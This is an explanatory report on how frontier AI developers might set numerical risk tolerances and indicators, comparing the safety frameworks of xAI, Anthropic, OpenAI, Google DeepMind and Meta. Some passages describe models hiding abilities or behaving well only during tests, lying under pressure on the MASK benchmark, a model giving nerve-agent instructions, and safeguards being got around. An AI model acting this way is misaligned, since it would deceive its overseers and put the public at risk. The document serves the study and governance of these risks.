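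Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work as well for AI, because it leaves out benefits such as basic scientific advances. Using revenue could also permit far too much harm. If the ratio were $1 billion of revenue for each expected death, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would be allowed 50 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 5% annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. The allowance would also grow with sales. Koessler and colleagues still think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because AI may have no comparable industry to copy.

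None of these methods can produce the right number by itself, but they are more useful for ruling numbers out. For example, none of the industrial limits above would support tolerating a 1 in 100 annual chance of an event with 1,000 deaths.

### Choosing a baseline

ONR's limits are absolute and apply to all the risk from accidents at a site. An AI developer will often want to count only the marginal risk that its model adds to a baseline. The amount it counts depends on whether that baseline is fixed or moves.

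Suppose the chance of a certain kind of deadly attack was 1% a year in 2023. A developer decides that no release may add more than 0.2 percentage points, and each new model raises the risk by 0.1 points. If the developer compares each model with its predecessor, 20 releases in a row can pass while the chance of an attack rises to 3% a year. If it compares each model with the 2023 level, the third model would exceed the limit, and the developer would have to improve its safeguards or not release it.

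The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this gradual rise "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper also describes problems with fixed baselines. A developer that keeps to one could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

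Deciding whether a model caused a harm is harder when rivals offer similar models. One option is the "but-for" test from law, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. Suppose two companies offer models that could each have guided the same attacker in a deadly attack. Each company can say that the attacker would have used the other's model, so neither counts the deaths. Koessler and colleagues also worry that if developers measure risk against a baseline that includes models their competitors are expected to release, every developer might behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

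In June 2025, when the Forum published its survey, its members handled baselines differently. Anthropic assessed risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, under a policy it has since rewritten. Meta counted only "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similar system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's test of overall risk is a useful check on creep if the company measures that risk from a fixed date.

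If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another may protect very few people. A developer therefore has some reason to consider rivals' models, but it should record two figures rather than choose the more convenient one. It could apply its tolerance to the total risk that all its models together have added since a fixed date. It could separately estimate how much one more release would add to the risk from rivals' models, and use that estimate to judge what a delay would achieve. Applying the tolerance to the total would prevent a developer's successive releases from gradually exceeding it, but ten developers could still each add the full amount.

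### How small risks add up

The American launch rules mentioned earlier, which merged three limits of 30 in a million into one of 100 in a million, are the simplest case of addition. According to Koessler and colleagues, the aim was to simplify licensing. The change also lets the operator of a rocket with little toxic fuel use most of the 100 in a million for debris, which was previously limited to 30.

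An AI developer has to divide its tolerance more ways, by hazard and by model. Suppose the imaginary developer splits its tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year equally between four hazards: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over its models. Each hazard gets 25 in a million a year. If the company releases five models a year, each model gets 5 in a million for each hazard.

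Even that limit is too high if models stay in use for more than a year. With a two-year life, ten models would be in service at once, and each could carry a risk of only 2.5 in a million. The limit for each model also falls if the company releases models more often.

A tolerance must also specify the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit would match the business cycle, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A limit that counted only deaths within a year of a model's release would miss deaths from a weapon that took longer to develop. Averaging risk over the period can also hide a short spell of high risk. If weak safeguards put a model's risk at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year for its first month, and the risk then fell to zero, the average over the year would be about 1 in 12,000, and the model would meet the tolerance. ONR's draft warns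 inspectors that an operator should not justify a period of heightened risk only by averaging it over a longer one.

For the public, the total risk across all companies matters more than any one company's share. Ten developers that each used the full 1 in 10,000 every year for 20 years would together create about a 2% chance of at least one catastrophe, if the risks were independent. Keeping the 20-year total to 0.1% would require each developer to stay within 5 in a million a year. No single company can guarantee such a total, because it doesn't control how many competitors it has, but a regulator could set one and divide it among developers.

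Independence means that a catastrophe at one company does not change the chance of one at another. In practice, several companies might use the same flawed safeguard, and their models might fail together. This would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the failures would happen in the same years. If all ten companies always failed together, that chance would be only about 0.2% over 20 years. The expected number of catastrophes would stay the same, because ten would happen at once.

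Other connections between risks raise the total. An attacker might use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to carry it out, even though each company had tested its own model alone and found it safe. A cyberattack on hospitals during a pandemic could kill more people than the two events would separately. In such cases, the companies' individual estimates would be too low, and so would their sum.

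Companies can also share a mistake in how they estimate risk, and a shared mistake cannot partly cancel out across companies the way independent mistakes might. If all ten companies used the same method and the true risk were ten times their estimate, the chance of a catastrophe over 20 years would be about 18%, not 2%.

### One level for every hazard

A developer could set the same limit for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The main argument for this is that it makes spending on safety consistent. Koessler and colleagues admit that a company could get this benefit without setting any limit, just by estimating each risk in the same unit and spending accordingly.

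Equal limits can also waste money. Suppose a developer's biological risk is 60 in a million a year and its cyber risk is 30. With a limit of 40 for each, it has to cut the biological risk by 20, even if that is very expensive. With a combined limit of 80, it has to cut only 10 from the total and can choose the cheapest way to do it. The combined limit leaves a total risk of 80 rather than 70, but the developer could use some of the money it saved to reduce the risk further. The argument about spending therefore supports a common unit and a combined limit more strongly than an equal limit for each hazard.

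One argument against treating all hazards alike is that some risks can be estimated much more accurately than others. Cyberattacks have a long record, whereas nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and kill thousands of people. Suppose a developer estimates both risks at 10 in a million, but the cyber estimate could be too low by a factor of 3 and the loss-of-control estimate by a factor of 100. The true risks could then be as high as 30 and 1,000 in a million. The developer could keep the same limit for both and compare the top of each range with it. Loss of control would then need much stronger safeguards or much better evidence to meet that limit.

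ONR's draft generally uses best estimates of risk for comparison with its bounds, but inspectors may focus mainly on the hazard itself when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For an AI developer, this would mean paying more attention to the worst a model could do when nobody can say how likely that is.

Some harms also deserve a lower limit because they are permanent. A society can rebuild after an attack on its power grid, but it may never regain control once an AI system has taken it. Nuclear regulation has a separate requirement for some of the worst accidents. In its draft, ONR expects operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" large or early releases of radiation, meaning that the accident is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

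A special limit for permanent harm can distract from disasters that fall just short of it. An essay in Breakthrough Journal criticises a 2025 study in which RAND, a research organisation, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. A developer that used extinction as its standard might rule it out too.

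The better design is a single ceiling on the combined risk from all catastrophic hazards, with a stricter limit inside it for irreversible harms. The ceiling would cover the nuclear war in RAND's study, and the stricter limit would stop a company from using its whole allowance on the risk of losing control. Neither limit need change when a hazard becomes cheaper or more profitable to take on.

### The objection to stating any number

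Some developers resist putting a number on catastrophic risk. When representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, its speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the worst-case risk of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none of the four could.

KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer, who leads policy development and operations at OpenAI, replied that she didn't know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, and that it didn't matter because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

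Dwyer's answer was more informative than Menin acknowledged. If 1% is far too much, OpenAI's tolerance must be well below 1%, though Dwyer didn't say over what period or for how many companies. The combined risk from the ten developers in the earlier example would exceed 1% within about ten years, even if each kept to 1 in 10,000 a year. Her phrase "extremely strong case" also expresses a tolerance, but in words. The FAA uses a similar phrase, "extremely improbable", but defines it and attaches a number so that a manufacturer and an inspector can tell whether they mean the same thing.

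Menin also asked about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview published the day before. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable. Both can be right, because a company may have some appetite for ordinary harm and almost none for catastrophe. A stated tolerance would specify where ordinary harm ends and catastrophe begins, which neither of them did.

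The Breakthrough Journal essay raises a more serious objection to "p(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity or does comparable damage. The essay claims no special expertise in AI but draws on years spent examining predictions of environmental disaster. It argues that precise-looking claims about catastrophe deserve distrust, and that people should examine the assumptions behind them and the steps that would lead to catastrophe. It still accepts that AI brings real risks. The hearing gave this objection some support. While the companies offered no figure, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path.

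A tolerance is a decision about how likely a disaster may be before a company has to stop. A company can set one even if it has good reason to distrust estimates, which are claims about how likely the disaster is and can be proved wrong by evidence. Two people who disagree completely about the danger of a model could agree that it should not be released if it adds more than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, and they would then know that their disagreement was about the evidence.

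A company that refuses to state a tolerance still accepts some level of risk with every release, as Koessler and colleagues' earlier example showed. If it releases a model that it believes adds a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, it has shown that it will accept a possible 1 in 1,000. Withholding the figure doesn't reduce the danger, and it prevents the people who bear the risk from objecting to it.

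That reply shows that a tolerance is unavoidable, but not that a number will make anyone safer. A number could make a company overconfident or give it a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves, or require companies to have a different assessor estimate the likelihood of each step towards a disaster. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate the chance that a model helps someone get the materials, and another the chance that it helps them release the weapon. Neither would know how their answer affected the overall estimate, so they would find it harder to aim for a convenient result.

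## Turning a tolerance into indicators that can be measured

A developer can't directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, but it can measure how well a model does on a test of hacking or biology and how often its filters stop a forbidden request. To keep to a tolerance, it needs to know which of those results would mean the risk is too high. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, propose a way to work this out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrowing from nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has since used their terms to score developers' policies.

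### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

The method starts with the tolerance, which Campos and colleagues prefer to state as a likelihood and a severity. If the severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability attached to a description of the harm. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This example illustrates the form of a tolerance, but 10% is far above any of the industrial limits in the last section. A developer that concentrates on coding might allocate more of its tolerance to cyberattacks and less to other hazards.

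Next, the developer builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. The developer starts from published lists of risks and from open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for unlisted dangers. It may have to revise the risk model after an unexpected finding. For example, it may have assumed that an AI model can help with a weapon only by using knowledge from its training, and then find that the model can also work from long technical documents that a user pastes in.

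The developer then chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, and sets a threshold on it. The indicator is usually a test score, and Campos and colleagues want the test to have a clear real-world meaning. For example, a developer could ask experts which hacking task a model would need to be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The developer should also watch for signs outside its laboratory, such as criminals using language models more.

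Each risk indicator needs a matching key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. One kind covers security against theft of the model. Another covers safeguards on its use, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get around them. A third kind is needed once a model can cause serious harm by itself, to measure the evidence that it won't. Campos and colleagues reported in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could provide strong evidence of this.

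If the risk indicator reaches a given value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example based on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model completes 60% of them, the developer must secure it to a specified level to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

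Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, the risk model determines the third. A developer that builds more capable models without improving its safeguards has therefore raised its tolerance, even if it never changes the written one. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer mostly has to control capability. For a company that pursues research aggressively, a fixed tolerance then limits how capable its models can be until its safeguards improve.

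Campos and colleagues propose doing most of this work before the main training run, when there is still time to build safeguards and no release date to meet. Developers can forecast roughly how capable a model will be, and which thresholds it is likely to cross, from the computing power they plan to use. They still need to test the model repeatedly during training, because it could escape control before release.

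### A chain of steps with a probability at each one

A simple risk model is a chain of events that must all happen before there is any harm. The table below shows an invented chain for a deadly attack. Each figure is the chance that an attacker completes the step, given that they completed the ones before it.

| Step | Without the AI model | With the AI model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Find the money and people | 20% | 20% |
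| Learn what to do | 10% | 25% |
| Do the technical work | 25% | 50% |
| Avoid being caught | 20% | 20% |
| All four steps | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. The AI model helps with only two steps, but it makes an attempt five times as likely to succeed. If there are 10 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.05 a year, or from one a century to five. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.04 successful attacks a year.

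Some of the numbers can come from police and company records, which might show how often attackers get caught. Experts can estimate the steps that have no record, using test results to judge how much a model would help. In the table, they might have judged that a model with a certain score on a biology test would raise the probability of the second step from 10% to 25%. That score then becomes the threshold for the risk indicator.

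Multiplying the estimates also compounds their errors. If all four estimates in the right-hand column were too low by a factor of 1.8, the product would be too low by a factor of more than ten. The chain can also leave out effects, such as the extra attackers an AI model may attract by making an attack easier. If the number of attempts doubled to 20, the marginal risk would rise from 0.04 to 0.09.

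### How strong the safeguards need to be

Suppose the developer's tolerance is 0.01 extra attacks a year. Without safeguards, its model would add 0.04, so the safeguards must prevent 0.03, or 75% of the increase. This gives the conditional rule that if the model reaches the threshold score, its safeguards must stop at least 75% of the extra attacks. The table below shows what happens if the estimated increase is ten times too high or too low.

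| True increase in attacks per year | Share that safeguards must remove | What remains if they remove 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | None | 0.001 |
| 0.04 | 75% | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 97.5% | 0.1 |

A developer that can't tell these rows apart doesn't know whether it needs no safeguards at all or nearly perfect ones. If it builds safeguards and the true increase is in the top row, it has wasted money and annoyed some honest users. If it doesn't build them and the true increase is in the bottom row, it is exceeding its tolerance by a factor of ten and could easily take years to find out.

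If the three rows are equally likely, the average increase is 0.148 attacks a year, nearly four times the middle estimate, because the bottom row contributes most of it. Safeguards would have to remove about 93% of the increase to keep the average within the tolerance. A developer that wants to be reasonably sure of staying within its tolerance, and not just to do so on average, should plan for the bottom row, which requires safeguards that remove 97.5%. The middle estimate requires only 75%, and the developer needs the extra protection because it doesn't know the risk more accurately. Research that narrows the estimate can therefore save the developer money on safeguards or allow it to release a more capable model.

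A stricter control threshold is also harder to verify. Safeguards that remove 97.5% of the increase let through one in 40 of the extra attacks, compared with one in four for safeguards that remove 75%. Suppose the developer hires testers to attack its safeguards, and their success rate is a fair guide to that of real attackers. Even if 40 testers all failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. To be 95% confident that it was below 2.5%, the developer would need about 120 testers, all of whom failed.

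### What experts have estimated so far

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI, applies a similar method to cybercrime. Its nine risk models cover attacks ranging from amateurs' fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected damage in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

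The researchers first estimated these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could complete a particular task from one of two tests, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom worked on one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers asked each expert for 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then made a second round of estimates. This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce estimates for all nine scenarios in the role of five different experts.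 One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a future model that could complete every task in both tests. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best current models appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the drop to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates did, and these narrower ranges excluded rare, very expensive attacks, which lowered the average.

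The ransomware scenario shows how much the estimates depend on who makes them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the probabilities and quantities together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The average of the human estimates was above the range containing the middle half of them because, as in the invented example, a few values were very high.

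Some of the human answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer however difficult the task was. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers because experts can use a specific figure for each step to find exactly where they disagree, which is much harder with labels such as "high" and "low".

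For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

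An increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the imaginary developer's tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the event is at least 100 times as deadly as the smallest one that tolerance covers. If one company's models caused the whole increase, its safeguards would have to remove more than 99% of it to meet that tolerance. No company should use the figure directly, because it covers every developer's models and is an opinion about something that has never happened. But it suggests that a developer with a tolerance as low as 1 in 10,000 would need very strong safeguards once its models reached those levels.

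Researchers can't wait for an epidemic to test forecasts of one, but they can test forecasts of the steps that lead to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted the results of a randomised trial measuring how much language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters with a strong record on other subjects did better than the specialists in virology and biosecurity. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. Participants also judged that if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would only double. A developer that used such a trial as its risk indicator would therefore be wrong to assume that risk rises in proportion to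 the result.

### How indicators fail

A risk indicator stops working when models can complete every exercise in the test it relies on. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 12.5% of the Cybench exercises in May 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% by October 2025. A developer that adopted the fictional 60% threshold when Campos and colleagues published it in February 2025 would have been close to it within eight months. When a model completes all 40 exercises, researchers call the test saturated. The score then shows only that the model is good enough to solve the hardest exercise, and it could be far better. Before that happens, a developer needs a harder test and new expert estimates of what a high score on it would mean.

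Models may also recognise when they are being tested. xAI warned in its 2025 frameworks, including its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), that a model may then behave differently, whether intentionally or not. A model that hides its abilities would keep a risk indicator low, and one that behaves well only during tests would make a control indicator look good. Both errors make the developer underestimate the risk, so it can't expect them to cancel out.

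Even an accurate score may measure the wrong ability. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the models of the time increased risk most for email fraud by amateurs, because the models could research targets and write personal messages. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests these skills, so the researchers had to assume that a model's hacking ability gave some indication of how well it could deceive people, which they list as a limitation. A developer that watched only its models' hacking scores might see no change while email fraud became much more effective.

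Finally, a measure becomes less reliable when people try to improve their score on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A developer whose model must refuse 95% of the questions on a list can train it to recognise questions like those. The model would meet the threshold, but someone who asks for the same information in a different way might still get an answer. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers fix the failures they can see, and those are the ones the test reveals.

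### What xAI's numbers limited

xAI's August 2025 framework, still in force that November, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. An earlier version, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), gave example thresholds for capability, such as 15% on a virology test where expert virologists averaged 22.1%, but xAI left these out in August.

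xAI did define the harm it was most concerned about when it came to misuse, which was more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. But it gave no acceptable likelihood for such an event and no risk model to connect it with the two conditions. Nor did the conditions become stricter as models improved. A model that knows little biology and one that outperforms virologists could both answer 1 in 20 restricted questions, although the answers from the second would be far more dangerous.

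Two models that both just meet the limit of 1 in 20 could also offer very different levels of protection. One might always answer the same 5% of questions and always refuse the rest, so someone who needed information from the other 95% would get nothing. Another might answer any question 5% of the time, so a user who asked the same question 50 times would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one answer.

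*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied when users try to trick the model. xAI had reported that its Grok 4 model answered only 0% or 1% of harmful questions even when users tried to trick it. According to the post, about a week after xAI announced its safeguards, the model complied with a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent, though it later stopped. This suggests that xAI's test questions differed from what a real user might type, although one such request doesn't establish how often the safeguards failed.

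The link between MASK and loss of control is weaker still. In one of its questions, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes, but says no when asked neutrally, it has lied. The post argues that a model that lies because someone told it to promote a zoo is different from one that secretly pursues its own goals, which might well behave honestly in a test. Honesty still has some connection to control, because a developer needs truthful answers from a model to supervise it. But nobody has shown what chance of losing control corresponds to a dishonesty rate of 50%.

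The limit is also lenient because evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could meet it while rarely giving an honest answer. According to the post, Grok 2, an older model, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time.

Even so, xAI soon released a model that exceeded the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, describes a fast model for writing software and reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that the company didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Those may be good reasons to think the model was safe, but the framework made no exception for weaker models or coding models.

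Results for another model show how much can depend on how a company runs a test. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers who use the model through Microsoft's cloud service, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before it answers and 63% when it doesn't. The first rate is within the limit and the second exceeds it, but xAI's framework didn't specify which setting counted.

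xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version from December, kept both conditions. Neither appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now promises to model its risks, estimate their probability and severity, and proceed only if they are acceptable with a margin of security. This is closer to the method of Campos and colleagues than the old conditions were. However, xAI doesn't publish the level it considers acceptable, the size of the margin or the test scores that would concern it. It adds that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

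The old numbers limited very little harm, so dropping them may not have made xAI's models more dangerous. But they allowed outsiders to notice that xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of its own policy. Nobody outside the company could detect a similar breach of the 2026 version. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on many aspects of safety, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh that July and gave it a failing grade.

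### Deciding before or after the result

A defender of xAI's new approach could argue that judgement is better than an unreliable threshold. A fixed threshold can stop a harmless model because the test is flawed, or let a dangerous one through because the test is out of date. People who look at all the evidence can correct for both errors. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

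However, managers who already know the result have an incentive to find a valuable model's risk acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues warned. A team under pressure is likely to find an innocent explanation for almost any bad score. xAI's explanation for the coding model's score might have been correct, but it would have been more convincing if xAI had written an exception for coding models into its framework before it knew the score. If a company sets an indicator in advance, even an imperfect one, it at least has to explain itself when it wants to proceed despite a bad score.

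The strongest objection to fixing a threshold in advance is that it only moves the pressure to an earlier stage. A developer that knows its limit can choose a risk model that leaves out awkward scenarios, or experts who tend to give low estimates. In the invented example, the safeguards had to remove 75% of the increase because the developer estimated that the AI model raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it had estimated 0.2% instead, the estimated increase would have equalled the tolerance of 0.01 attacks a year, and the developer would have needed no safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to prove that 0.5% was the better estimate.

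This is a good argument for having someone other than the developer make the estimates, for instance by giving each step to a different assessor, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. It is a weaker argument for waiting until the result is known, because a developer willing to skew its estimates beforehand would hardly be more objective afterwards. If the developer publishes its risk model and thresholds before training, critics also have months to dispute them.

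A developer could combine the two approaches by using judgement only to add restrictions. If a model crosses a threshold, the consequence that the developer set in advance would apply. If the model stays below it, managers could still decide that other evidence makes it too dangerous to release. The developer would need a way to correct a bad threshold, or it would eventually be stuck with a saturated test or a limit that stops harmless models. It could allow itself to loosen a threshold only for models it has not yet trained. Under that rule, xAI could have relaxed its limit on dishonesty for future coding models, but it would have had to improve Grok Code Fast 1 or hold it back.

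## The thresholds in AI developers' published frameworks

xAI was unusual in publishing limits as numbers that outsiders could check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta state their thresholds mainly in words. It is easy to promise to act at a threshold while no model comes near it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI built models that approached or crossed some of their thresholds, and both companies revised their frameworks or began to.

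### Four frameworks compared

The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). Meta introduced its framework in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*.

| Developer | Hazards with thresholds | Example of a threshold | What reaching it requires | Likelihood stated |
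|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Planned safeguards and a published account of the risk; a delay only in some competitive situations | None |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | High: a model could widen existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open new ones | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | None |
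| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated research | A model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a written safety argument that the company's governance body accepts before release | None |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | High: a model brings a catastrophic scenario significantly closer. Critical: it would uniquely make one possible | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stop development | None |

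None of the four companies states the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. OpenAI sets only the severity half of a risk threshold, through the figures for severe harm described earlier. Anthropic gives no figures for severity or probability. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and addresses the figures in laws such as California's in separate documents.

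The frameworks also cover different hazards. Anthropic is the only one of the four companies without a threshold for cyberattacks, and Meta has none for models that automate research or escape control. Google DeepMind has one for manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped in 2025. A model that could shut down a power grid but was weak in biology might therefore cross a threshold at the other three companies but not at Anthropic, which would have to handle the risk through its usage policy or its general judgement.

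Meta's definition of its critical level includes the word "uniquely", so whether a model meets it depends on what else is available. A rival's release can therefore move a Meta model from above the threshold to below it without any change to the model. Meta also considers the benefits of its technology, so a model with greater expected benefits could justify more risk.

Anthropic separates its own plans for each threshold from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for known weapons, it plans to keep its existing protections, including automatic filters on conversations, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard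 but doesn't guarantee it. The recommendations for the automated research threshold are much more demanding. A developer would need security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, and internal controls that even its chief executive could not get around. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following its recommendations unilaterally.

"Significantly more likely" is a risk threshold without a number. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a small team is 1 in 1,000, and a new model raises it to 1.2 in 1,000. One reviewer could consider that 20% increase significant, and another could consider it too small to measure. The increase is 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit for the imaginary developer with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

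Anthropic acknowledges that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for an argument instead. It also admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

### How 12 frameworks scored

The four companies are typical in leaving out likelihoods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. It turned the method of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company on each criterion, it recorded a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested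 improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by using practices that others already have.

Copying would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance and choosing indicators. The same calculation gave only 39% for this part, compared with 75% for governance. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, in numbers or in words. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers not already on their lists. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

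The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring also involved subjective judgement. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the study and the method that supplied its criteria, so a low score partly reflects a company's decision to design its framework differently from that method. For example, a developer that relies on detailed safety arguments instead of paired indicators would lose marks even if its models were safer. The finding on tolerance is more robust, because companies could also have earned marks for a clear description in words.

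Anthropic's score is now out of date. In February 2026, two months after the study appeared, the company replaced the policy that the score was based on.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its old policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It never quantified "acceptable". But the commitment did not depend on anyone else, and Anthropic would have to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, called this a binary trigger.

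Anthropic removed the trigger in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.4 still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's competitors.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
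|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay as needed |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |

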